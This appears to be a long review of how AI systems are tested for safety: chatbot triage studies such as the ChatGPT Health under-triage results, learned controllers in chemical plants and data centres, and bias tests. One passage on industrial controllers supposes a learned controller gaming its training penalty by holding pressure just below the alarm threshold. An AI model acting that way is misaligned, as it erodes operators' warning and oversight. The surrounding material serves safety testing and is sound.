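All of these scores depend on the reference levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that their physicians agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90. Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If chance produced 30% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.90 would mean the physicians agreed 93% of the time. Outside doctors might well agree less, because all three physicians co-wrote the study and worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled.

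Sending each prompt only once also fails to show how much a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, an older study of GPT-4, combined nine prompts with 391 simulated patients and ran each combination ten times. This design can distinguish variation between repeats of a prompt from variation between wordings, which the ChatGPT Health test can't do because it used one template and no repeats.

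### Where the 52% comes from

In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health's accuracy was lowest at level A (nonurgent, 35%) and level D (emergency, 48%). The study's abstract says the most dangerous failures occurred in "nonurgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)", so readers could easily mistake these accuracies for error rates, which were 65% and 52%.

The errors at level A were all over-triage, mostly by one level, and the software sent none of those patients to an emergency department. Some of these errors are debatable. The software recommended home care every time for a sore throat with a negative strep test. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, often to check for strep.

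The 52% under-triage of emergencies is 33 of 64 responses, and Ramaswamy and colleagues break it down by illness in their supplement:

| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only | Under-triaged, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

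Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. With ketoacidosis, the software made mistakes only when it had the laboratory results that confirmed the diagnosis. In its explanations, it identified early or mild ketoacidosis but treated normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. In the asthma case, it noted the slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but added that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the software recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger depends on how the illness will develop. That is plausible, but two illnesses are weak evidence for it.

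The 64 responses are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from four texts with 16 small variations each, and answers to nearly identical texts tend to agree. A standard correction gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, $m$ is the number per vignette, and $\rho$ measures how similar the answers to one vignette are. The counts in the table give a $\rho$ of about 0.62, so the 64 responses carry roughly as much information as six independent ones. A referee raised the same problem in the journal's *Peer Review File*, objecting that the model had not really been tested 960 times if the variations hardly affected its output. According to the file, the team ran the four textbook emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, so an update in between could explain part of the contrast.

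Twelve of the 15 borderline scenarios, including appendicitis and internal bleeding, allowed either C or the more urgent D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 72.7% of the 384 responses to these scenarios. The physicians had accepted C, so these answers don't count as errors, but they suggest that the software tends to choose the less urgent option for a much wider range of illnesses than asthma and ketoacidosis.

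The system's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. Confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the team compared answers to the same vignette. Similarly, in the psychiatric test of 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes, the chatbots made 23 emergency under-triage errors and reported high confidence in every case.

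### Misleading remarks and missing crisis messages

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a significant effect from the remarks about seriousness but none from race, sex or obstacles to care. In one remark, the patient said a friend thought the problem was nothing serious. With a remark, the share of borderline answers that shifted to another level rose fourfold, from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The published odds ratio of 11.7 compares answers within the same vignette, so it doesn't mean that shifts became twelve times as common.

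According to the abstract, this happened because family or friends played down symptoms. But according to the methods section, some remarks raised a false alarm instead, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In the clear cases, under-triage was slightly lower with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), but the difference could be due to chance. The remarks therefore made borderline answers less stable, but there is only weak evidence that they made the recommended care less urgent.

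As a separate safeguard, ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline at any triage level. One vignette described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

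The team then tested more cases, bringing the total to seven scenarios and 224 responses. Ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered the banner. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 with passive thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this pattern as inverted relative to clinical risk. That seems too strong, since all 23 banners for patients without a method came from a single scenario. Still, the banner appeared too erratically for a patient to predict when it would be shown.

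### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the result came from the rules for answering. People who consult a chatbot don't usually demand a single letter or forbid it to ask questions. The researchers took the plain version of each of the 60 vignettes, without added remarks or obstacles, and ran it through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared four formats:

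| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer as one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, while emergency under-triage tripled between the lowest and highest rows. The emergency figures are based on the same two illnesses as the original study.

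The free-text answers scored badly mainly because the scale has no level for "today". In a typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the chatbot told the patient to check their ketones, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. Two language models had to assign each answer a letter based on its main recommendation, and they scored this kind of advice as C. No free-text answer to the emergency vignettes scored lower than C. Across all the vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made urgent care depend on information the chatbot did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient.

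In a separate experiment, on an asthma case that the researchers had created, free text had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models did so in all 25 attempts in both formats. Requiring a letter can therefore cause failures in one case and prevent them in another, and a test that uses only one format won't show which has happened.

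The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region, so its results don't show that the product triages correctly. On the asthma case with measurements, all six models chose the emergency department in both of their runs with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16 responses to the same template. The format alone can't explain that difference. The model ChatGPT Health ran on, called gpt-5-mini, may partly explain it.

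Testing only the plain version of each vignette may also have missed some failures. ChatGPT Health answered the plain version of the symptom-only asthma case correctly but under-triaged all 15 variations of it. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried all 16 variations of the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 variations without a remark about seriousness, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. These results support the original decision to vary the cases, even though 16 variations are not 16 independent tests.

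The reference levels are also open to dispute. Symptom-only asthma was the one emergency that the six models mostly under-triaged in every format. The case leaves out the measurements that pointed to failing breathing but is still labelled an emergency. A physician who checked a sample of the free-text answers to the symptom-only emergencies considered C appropriate and safe. In a follow-up, the same physician reviewed 15 contested answers from across the test and preferred a level within the reference range for only six. This was one doctor looking at deliberately difficult cases, but the result suggests that the original physicians agreed closely partly because they shared guidelines.

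The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots, or even ChatGPT Health alone, miss emergencies. The failures on asthma cases that included measurements are harder to dismiss, because the warning signs were in the message and other models acted on them.

### OpenAI's reply and newer models

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), the company also objected to an earlier study because the study had used an older version of ChatGPT.

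The replication gives some support to the point about conversations, since many free-text answers were the first half of an exchange. But chatbots can also do worse in real conversations than on tidy written cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin summarises a randomised study of 1,298 British adults who worked through medical scenarios with a chatbot or with their usual source, typically a search engine. Given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right course of action 56% of the time. When participants described the scenarios themselves, the figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than in the control group.

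Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with several turns, in which the tester writes the patient's replies in advance. The chatbot could ask questions before the tester scores it, and every model would face the same patient. The researchers call this the most important experiment missing from the field, and say their own work lacks it too.

Tests of newer models still mostly use single questions. The high-risk under-triage rates in the respiratory test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ranged from 8% to 22%. These rates are well below 52%, but the cases and scoring differ, so the comparison doesn't measure progress. Each rate is also based on only 50 cases, so ChatGPT-5.5's four errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

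### Real records, missing data and a change of hospital

Patient records describe real cases, and they have gaps that vignettes usually don't. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested triage on two sets of emergency records. Most of their results come from GPT-4o and o3-mini, OpenAI models that are now well out of date.

For the first set, they trained conventional software on 10,000 patients from 2014–2016 and tested it on 1,000 from 2017–2019, deliberately including incomplete records. For the second, from South Korea, they trained on 689 patients at one hospital and tested on 580 at another. For each new patient, they also gave 40 similar past cases to GPT-4o. Both sets use five urgency levels.

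| Method | Later years: accuracy | Under-triage | Other hospital: accuracy | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 59.3% | 22.8% | 35.1% | 57.0% |
| BioBERT (a small medical language model) with vital signs | 67.9% | 18.8% | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| o3-mini alone | 49.1% | 43.4% | 60.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 56.8% | 31.8% | 52.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar cases | 67.8% | 14.3% | 71.8% | 18.0% |

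On the later records, BioBERT matched GPT-4o with examples, but it fell far behind at the other hospital. For GPT-4o with examples at the other hospital, the paper reports 71.8% correct, 18.0% under-triaged and 21.2% over-triaged. These add up to 111%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the two error rates are right, the accuracy was about 61%, still well above BioBERT's.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models cope better than conventional software with missing data and a change of hospital. The results suggest this but don't isolate either effect. The paper doesn't score complete and incomplete records separately. It also has no test at the Korean hospital that supplied the training data, so readers can't tell how much the change of hospital reduced accuracy. The conventional programs may have done worse only because 689 patients were too few to train them on.

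In the same study, GPT-4o alone scored 78.7% on written cases from an official triage handbook, compared with 56.8% and 52.0% on the two sets of records. Some of the gap may arise because the handbook's cases are tidy and have agreed answers, whereas the reference levels in the larger set of records are the nurses' decisions on arrival, which can be mistaken. The under-triage rate was 16.9% on the handbook cases, higher on one set of records and lower on the other.

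Such figures are easier to interpret with a human baseline, which the ChatGPT Health study lacked. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and chatbots with physicians on children's emergency visits. Nurses chose the same triage level as the physicians for 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. On a five-level scale, accuracy near 50% may therefore be no worse than ordinary practice, although physicians aren't always right.

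In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study at a hospital in Riyadh, a senior consultant judged the cases where GPT-4 and the emergency physician disagreed, without seeing either answer. This is a fair way to settle disagreements, but the consultant did not review cases where the two agreed, so any mistake they both made would have gone unnoticed.

### Studies in working emergency departments

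Hospital triage software usually advises a nurse rather than a patient, and it often learns from outcomes instead of clinicians' labels. The system in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* uses the information available on arrival to predict a patient's chance of intensive care or death, chance of emergency surgery, and chance of admission. If either of the first two passes a set threshold, the system recommends one of the two most urgent levels. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose among the other three levels. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and can overrule it.

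Prospective evidence on AI triage systems is limited. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found only six studies from 2020 to 2025. Each had between 146 and 22,272 patients, and they included observational studies and trials of systems still in development.

The largest randomised comparison among recent studies is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), from Istanbul. It divided 18,000 adults equally among nurses using Infermedica (a commercial AI triage tool), the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System, the last two being standard methods. Patients in the AI group had fewer complications than those in the Manchester group (4.42% against 10.25%) and lower odds of dying in the department (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval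 0.32 to 0.47).

These results look too good, because an interval that narrow would normally require around 375 deaths among the 6,000 Manchester patients, or about 6%. That rate is hard to believe in a study that excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate threat to life. Boğa also cautions that the study covered one hospital for 23 days and could not firmly establish cause and effect. Even if the benefit is real, the study showed it only for trained nurses using software on patients already in hospital. The exclusions also removed many of the patients for whom under-triage matters most, so the study can't confirm or refute the failures found with vignettes.

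Evidence from primary care is closer to the situation of someone deciding at home. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, although the lowest figure came from a study that may have used a stricter definition. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by the software, but triage errors in either direction can't affect people who ignore the advice. In one study, 53% of patients the software rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

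## Testing controllers in industrial plants

A chemical plant can usually stop, whereas an emergency department has to keep working while someone checks a doubtful triage decision. Plant engineers therefore add separate equipment that stops the process when the controlling software is wrong. They test both the equipment and the software instead of trying to prove that the software is always right.

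### Layers of protection

Most hazardous plants have at least three layers of protection. The process controller adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. If a reading drifts too far, an alarm alerts an operator, who has some time to correct it. If the reading keeps drifting, a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down.

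Engineers call each occasion when the process needs the safety system a demand. The accident rate is

$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{demand}} \times P(\text{safety system fails} \mid \text{demand})$$

If a safety function faces one demand in ten years and fails once in 100 demands, there will be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year on average, or one per 1,000 years. The 1-in-100 figure typically comes from maintenance data. For example, a valve might stick about once in 50 years. If technicians test it every year, it stays stuck for six months on average before they find it, so it is out of action about 1% of the time.

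This multiplication works only if the safety system fails independently of whatever caused the demand. Suppose that 5% of demands happen because a level sensor reads too low, and that the safety system uses the same sensor. The safety system then fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest:

$$0.1 \times (0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.01) \approx 0.006$$

That is one accident in about 170 years instead of 1,000.

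A learned controller can violate the assumption in less visible ways. If its designers penalise it for setting off alarms during training, it may learn to hold the pressure just below the alarm threshold, which leaves operators little warning before a disturbance forces a shutdown. It may also take the plant into combinations of flow and temperature that nobody considered when sizing the safety valves, so the safety system would be most likely to fail when the controller had gone wrong.

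Even with fully independent layers, a controller that saves energy by running closer to a limit can place more demands on the safety system. At one demand a year, the same safety function allows an accident every century. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, a plant may not assume that its process controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years) unless the controller itself meets the standard.

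### Searching for a broken requirement

Falsification is an automated search, usually in simulation, for inputs that make a system break a written requirement. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes it as a common way to test the safety of control systems. The tester first writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. "The pressure stays below 10 bar for the next 60 minutes" becomes

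$$G_{[0,60]}\,(p < 10)$$

where $G$ means "at every moment in the interval". The requirement has a margin, called its robustness:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 60} \bigl(10 - p(t)\bigr)$$

If the pressure must stay below 10 bar and peaks at 9.2, the margin is 0.8. A peak of 10.3 bar gives −0.3, and a negative margin means the run broke the requirement. The margin is the smallest difference between the limit and the pressure during the run. For a requirement that something happens at some point in an interval, it is the largest difference in that interval. If the pressure must fall below 2 bar within five minutes of a shutdown but only gets down to 2.4, the margin is −0.4. When a requirement has two parts joined by "and", the smaller margin counts.

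The search then looks for inputs that push the margin below zero. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure, whereas falsification usually ignores how likely the inputs are. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the search with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards gives a peak of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of about 0.4. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement no longer applies by then. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 and a margin of about −0.2, so the search has found a failure.

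A search can easily miss a controller's failures. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) tests a small neural network that controls a simulated steam condenser. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second, and the tester can vary the steam flow only between 3.99 and 4.01. In 50 attempts each, neither random search nor simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts worse results to avoid getting stuck, found a failure. The researchers then added a local search that chose each step using the slope of the margin by which the pressure stayed within its limits. With this addition, both methods found a failure in all 50 attempts, using fewer than 90 simulations on average. The pressure left its band by less than 0.002 on average, so these failures would matter only if the limits had no slack built in.

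Most tools still fail to find inputs that make the condenser break its requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that allows each tool up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. One tool, FReaK, found such inputs in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. It fits a simple model to the runs so far, calculates the worst run possible under that model, and tries it in the full simulator. No other tool with a reported result found a failure, even though the team behind one had added a hint to vary the steam flow widely near the end. Another program, Part-X, estimated at 95% confidence that the share of failing inputs was zero, but FReaK's results show that such inputs exist. The two programs may not have searched exactly the same set of inputs.

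Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model, gpt-5-mini, to propose the inputs. Its prompt contained the requirement, the names of the signals and the results of up to ten earlier runs. It ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, and on six of them its first proposal worked every time. But it did much worse when the controller under test was a neural network:

| Requirement | FReaK: successes, average simulations | Language model: successes, average simulations |
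|---|---|---|
| Levitating magnet settles near its target | 10 of 10, 2.0 | 1 of 10, 97.0 |
| The same, with a wider tolerance | 10 of 10, 30.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Magnet passes through set positions at set times | 10 of 10, 192.3 | 10 of 10, 1.0 |
| Condenser pressure stays in its band | 10 of 10, 45.1 | 0 of 10 |

The language model was limited to 100 simulations to save money. This limit doesn't fully explain its three poor results, because FReaK averaged fewer than 50 simulations on each of those requirements. A more likely reason is that knowing what a throttle does helps in testing a car, but the name "steam flow" is little help in finding a tiny fluctuation that disrupts a neural network.

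### Injecting faults

These searches vary the plant's inputs but normally leave the sensors and software connections working. Fault injection breaks them on purpose. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, list several places to inject faults, including calls between pieces of software, messages on the network and sensor data. Testers can also delay, freeze or drop readings. If a tank is filling at 2 percentage points a minute, a reading five minutes old may be 10 points too low and still look normal.

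Carnegie Mellon University's tool for this is called ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures). Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, explain how it works:

1. The tester describes the messages that the system's parts exchange and writes safety rules, such as a 10-second limit on running the motors without the fans.
2. The tool chooses a message type, a field within it and a period of time. It takes a replacement value from a dictionary of awkward ones, such as infinity or "not a number" (NaN), which is the result of an invalid calculation.
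3. While the system runs, the tool replaces that field and passes everything else through unchanged. The control loop keeps working, so the test can reach states that occur only in normal operation.
4. A monitor watches for crashes, freezes and broken safety rules. Where it can replay the log of a failure, the tool cuts it down to the messages that caused the problem.

Hutchison and colleagues tested 17 systems over five years and analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. Of those bugs, 42% could be triggered by a bad value in a single field. In one robot, a speed reading of NaN disabled the speed limit. Checking whether NaN is greater than any number returns false, so the software never detected excess speed and the robot kept accelerating. Another vehicle ignored its speed limit in reverse because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit. A pressure limit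 in an industrial plant could fail in the same ways.

Simple checks on incoming values would have prevented most of the bugs. Rejecting impossible values would have prevented 58, and checking that related values agree would have prevented another 40. Such checks would not have prevented the other 14. But the tool is probably better at finding simple bugs than complicated ones, so these proportions may not hold for all the bugs in a system. The tests covered robots and vehicles, not chemical plants.

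Written safety rules made a large difference to which bugs the tests could detect. Across all the projects, about 69% of the bugs showed up as crashes or freezes, partly because some systems had no safety specification to check against. In one system with a specification, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or freeze. NREC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that built ASTAA, reports in *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* that the tool doesn't need source code. A plant owner could therefore use a similar tool on a controller whose vendor keeps the code secret.

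### Switching to a proven backup

Testing can't rule out every fault in a learned controller, so engineers often limit what a fault can do. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor checks the plant's state and hands control to a proven backup before the plant reaches a dangerous state. Koopman (2018) sketches this as a low-reliability machine-learning component inside a simple, high-reliability checker. The backup can be much simpler than the main controller because it only has to make the plant safe, and that short task leaves less time for something else to break.

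The switching point depends on how far things can go wrong before the backup takes effect. Take a tank that overflows at 100%, fills by at most 2 percentage points a minute and has an inlet valve that needs 3 minutes to close. In the worst case the tank keeps filling at full speed until the valve has shut, so the monitor must switch by

$$100 - 2 \times 3 = 94\%$$

A real monitor needs a larger safety margin. If the tank level can rise 2 percentage points between once-a-minute readings and the sensor can be wrong by 1 point, the limit drops to 91%. The monitor also has to switch when readings stop changing or arrive late, because a reading frozen at 80% would never reach the limit.

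With this arrangement, testers can replace the learned controller with a program that tries to overflow the tank, and check that the monitor and the valve always prevent it. They no longer have to show that the controller itself behaves well. The plant loses some capacity, since the tank can never be filled above 91%.

The main objection is that a backup limits harm only from hazards that someone has specified. The tank's monitor does nothing about a wrong ingredient or a pump running dry, and closing the inlet might raise the pressure upstream. The monitor's calculation also relies on assumptions about the plant. If the learned controller opens a second inlet and the tank fills at 4 percentage points a minute, switching to the backup at 94% is too late, and the tank overflows 90 seconds later with the valves half closed. Falsification is also limited to what people have specified, because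 it can only search for violations of written requirements.

Plant engineers check conventional controllers through hazard studies, in which a team goes through the equipment piece by piece and asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure were too high or too low. But these teams rely on experience of how people run the plant, and a learned controller may do things that no operator has tried. Operators at ENEOS Materials found this when the company's program moved the valves in unfamiliar ways. Keeping the controller within conditions in which the plant has already run reduces the problem, but it probably also reduces the savings that made the controller attractive.

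### Controllers in service

The program that controls the ENEOS distillation column has the best-documented record of any in a chemical plant. Before operators tried its proposals, engineers retrained the program whenever its behaviour was hard to explain. A revised version took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. According to Control Global, it used about 40% less steam than manual control in its first year, while coping with a seasonal temperature swing of roughly 40°C and with feedstock that varied from day to day. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption in March 2023. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in 2026 that the model had caused no problems in its four years of service and "was never the only safety barrier".

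Four years without trouble is encouraging but is weak evidence about rare accidents. By the $3/n$ bound, it shows with 95% confidence only that serious problems occur less than 0.75 times a year, or once every 16 months. Even a demand that occurs once in ten years is far rarer than that. The number of times the interlocks had to act would be better evidence about the controller's safety, but Control Global doesn't report it.

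Data centres have used similar controllers for longer. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how Google let a program control its cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effect of possible settings on energy use, and the program chose the most efficient settings that met its safety limits. It had several safeguards:

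- The program discarded any action in which it had low confidence.
- It checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checked it again.
- If the program broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state, with conventional rules as a backup.
- Operators could take over at any time.

The confidence check helps answer the objection about unspecified hazards, because it can reject an unfamiliar action even if no one has identified the danger. It fails if the program is wrong but its confidence is high. Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months, even though Google had narrowed the program's operating range for safety.

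Meta later trained a controller offline, in a simulator that started from historical data. *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that a policy learned online could breach service requirements or cause unsafe temperatures. By 2026, industry reports commonly gave double-digit savings. These figures don't measure safety, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that they are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could save.

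Power grids are harder to protect with a simple backup, because disconnecting customers may save the equipment but can endanger people who depend on electricity. Deciding who loses power first is a question of fairness as well as engineering. Equipment vendors have started with prediction. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, uses a model that predicts changes in grid frequency as its power-grid example. A wrong prediction doesn't open a circuit breaker by itself, but it can still mislead an operator.

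### Standards and official advice

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Under IEC 61511, a plant must identify its hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and show through design, analysis and regular testing that the function does so. Each function gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 2 function fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. Engineers must also consider whether one cause could disable several layers of protection. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at levels 2 to 4, but neither standard forbids a learned process controller outside the safety system.

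ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, deals with AI more directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The ENEOS column is an example of the second. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks without setting requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, TS 22440 also covers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The part with examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026.

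The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. It advises plant owners to:

- test AI on separate equipment first, then on realistic systems that are not in production, and only then in the working plant;
- set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people;
- add the new ways in which the AI can fail to existing safety and emergency procedures;
- keep large language models away from safety decisions, for which they "almost certainly should not" be used.

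CISA also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The ENEOS and Google controllers seem to conflict with this advice, since nobody approves their individual actions. But CISA accepts safety thresholds or readings from other sensors as triggers for human intervention, which is closer to how those systems work. This kind of oversight depends on operators being able to respond to a trigger in time.

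## Testing for unequal treatment

Unequal treatment is mainly a problem for triage software and driverless cars, because industrial controllers outside power grids mostly act on equipment rather than people. Testers look for it with counterfactual tests, which change a person's group in a test case, and with group tests, which compare error rates between groups of real people. Software can pass either test and still treat a group badly.

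### The two tests

The counterfactual test checks whether

$$f(c, A) = f(c, B)$$

where $f$ is the software's decision, $c$ is the clinical facts, and $A$ and $B$ are two groups. Real differences in health between the groups can't explain a changed answer, because the facts are identical.

The test assumes that the group doesn't affect the correct answer, which isn't always true. Sex affects how likely some illnesses are, and a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient whom they would otherwise send home to rest.

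The counterfactual test also overlooks proxies. Software that isn't given a patient's race can still respond to a postcode, a type of insurance or the tone of a clinical note, and changing "white" to "Black" leaves all of these in place. The test also misses unequal data quality. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. If a white patient and a Black patient both have a true level of 89%, the device might show 90% for the white patient and 93% for the Black patient. Software that treats anything below 92% as an emergency would then miss the Black patient's emergency, yet it would pass the counterfactual test because it doesn't use race.

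The group test can catch both problems because it uses real patients and their real measurements. A tester might check, for example, whether

$$P(\text{rated non-urgent} \mid \text{emergency}, A) = P(\text{rated non-urgent} \mid \text{emergency}, B)$$

However, this test can mistake a real clinical difference for bias, such as asthma causing a larger share of one group's emergencies. Comparing patients with the same illness and severity reduces this problem but can also hide bias. In the oximeter example, the record makes the Black patient look less ill, so adjusting for recorded oxygen would hide the missed emergency.

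The group test also needs a trustworthy record of who had an emergency. If nurses underrate women's symptoms and the tester uses their ratings as the reference, software that copies the nurses will appear fair.

### Race, sex and income in triage

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* summarises one of the largest counterfactual tests, which the hospital's researchers published in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations much more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when such care wasn't clinically necessary. The models recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income.

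An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases and compared each patient background with a version of the case that gave none. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was homeless. Differences in triage urgency were far smaller, and only two of the nine models had significant ones, of about 3%. The tests took place in September 2024 on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so they provide little evidence about current systems.

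Lee and colleagues ran a counterfactual test using 190 real patients. They wrote 12 versions of each patient, covering two sexes and six racial groups, and gave the resulting 2,280 scenarios to seven models from 2024 and early 2025. On the five-level scale, where 1 is the most urgent, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05.

The paper's text overstates its results. It reports significant bias in every model, but the main results table shows none for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. It also calls white men the least prioritised group across all models, but they came last, or tied for last, in only three of the seven models.

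The ChatGPT Health study found no statistically significant difference by race or sex, but it had too few cases to show equal treatment. The odds ratio for under-triage of Black patients compared with white patients was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53. The odds could be half as high for Black patients or more than seven times as high. The result for women compared with men was identical. Narrowing the uncertainty to 5 percentage points either way would take about 400 independent responses per group, but the study had 112 per group, from only 14 vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues also stated the patient's race only when the patient was Black, so they compared Black patients with patients whose race was not stated.

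In November 2026, Young and Matthews published a much stronger test for equality, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They asked 17 models to rate patients' pain and decide on opioids. The models included Beam, released in October 2026, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small or older. The researchers repeated each case for four races and two sexes, either stating the patient's identity or suggesting it with a name.

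None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence, counting a difference as equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely within a chosen margin. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for offering an opioid were less precise. The test could not show that nine of 238 differences were within 10 percentage points of zero, or that 68 were within 5. Six differences within single models remained significant after a less strict correction, and all six favoured Black patients.

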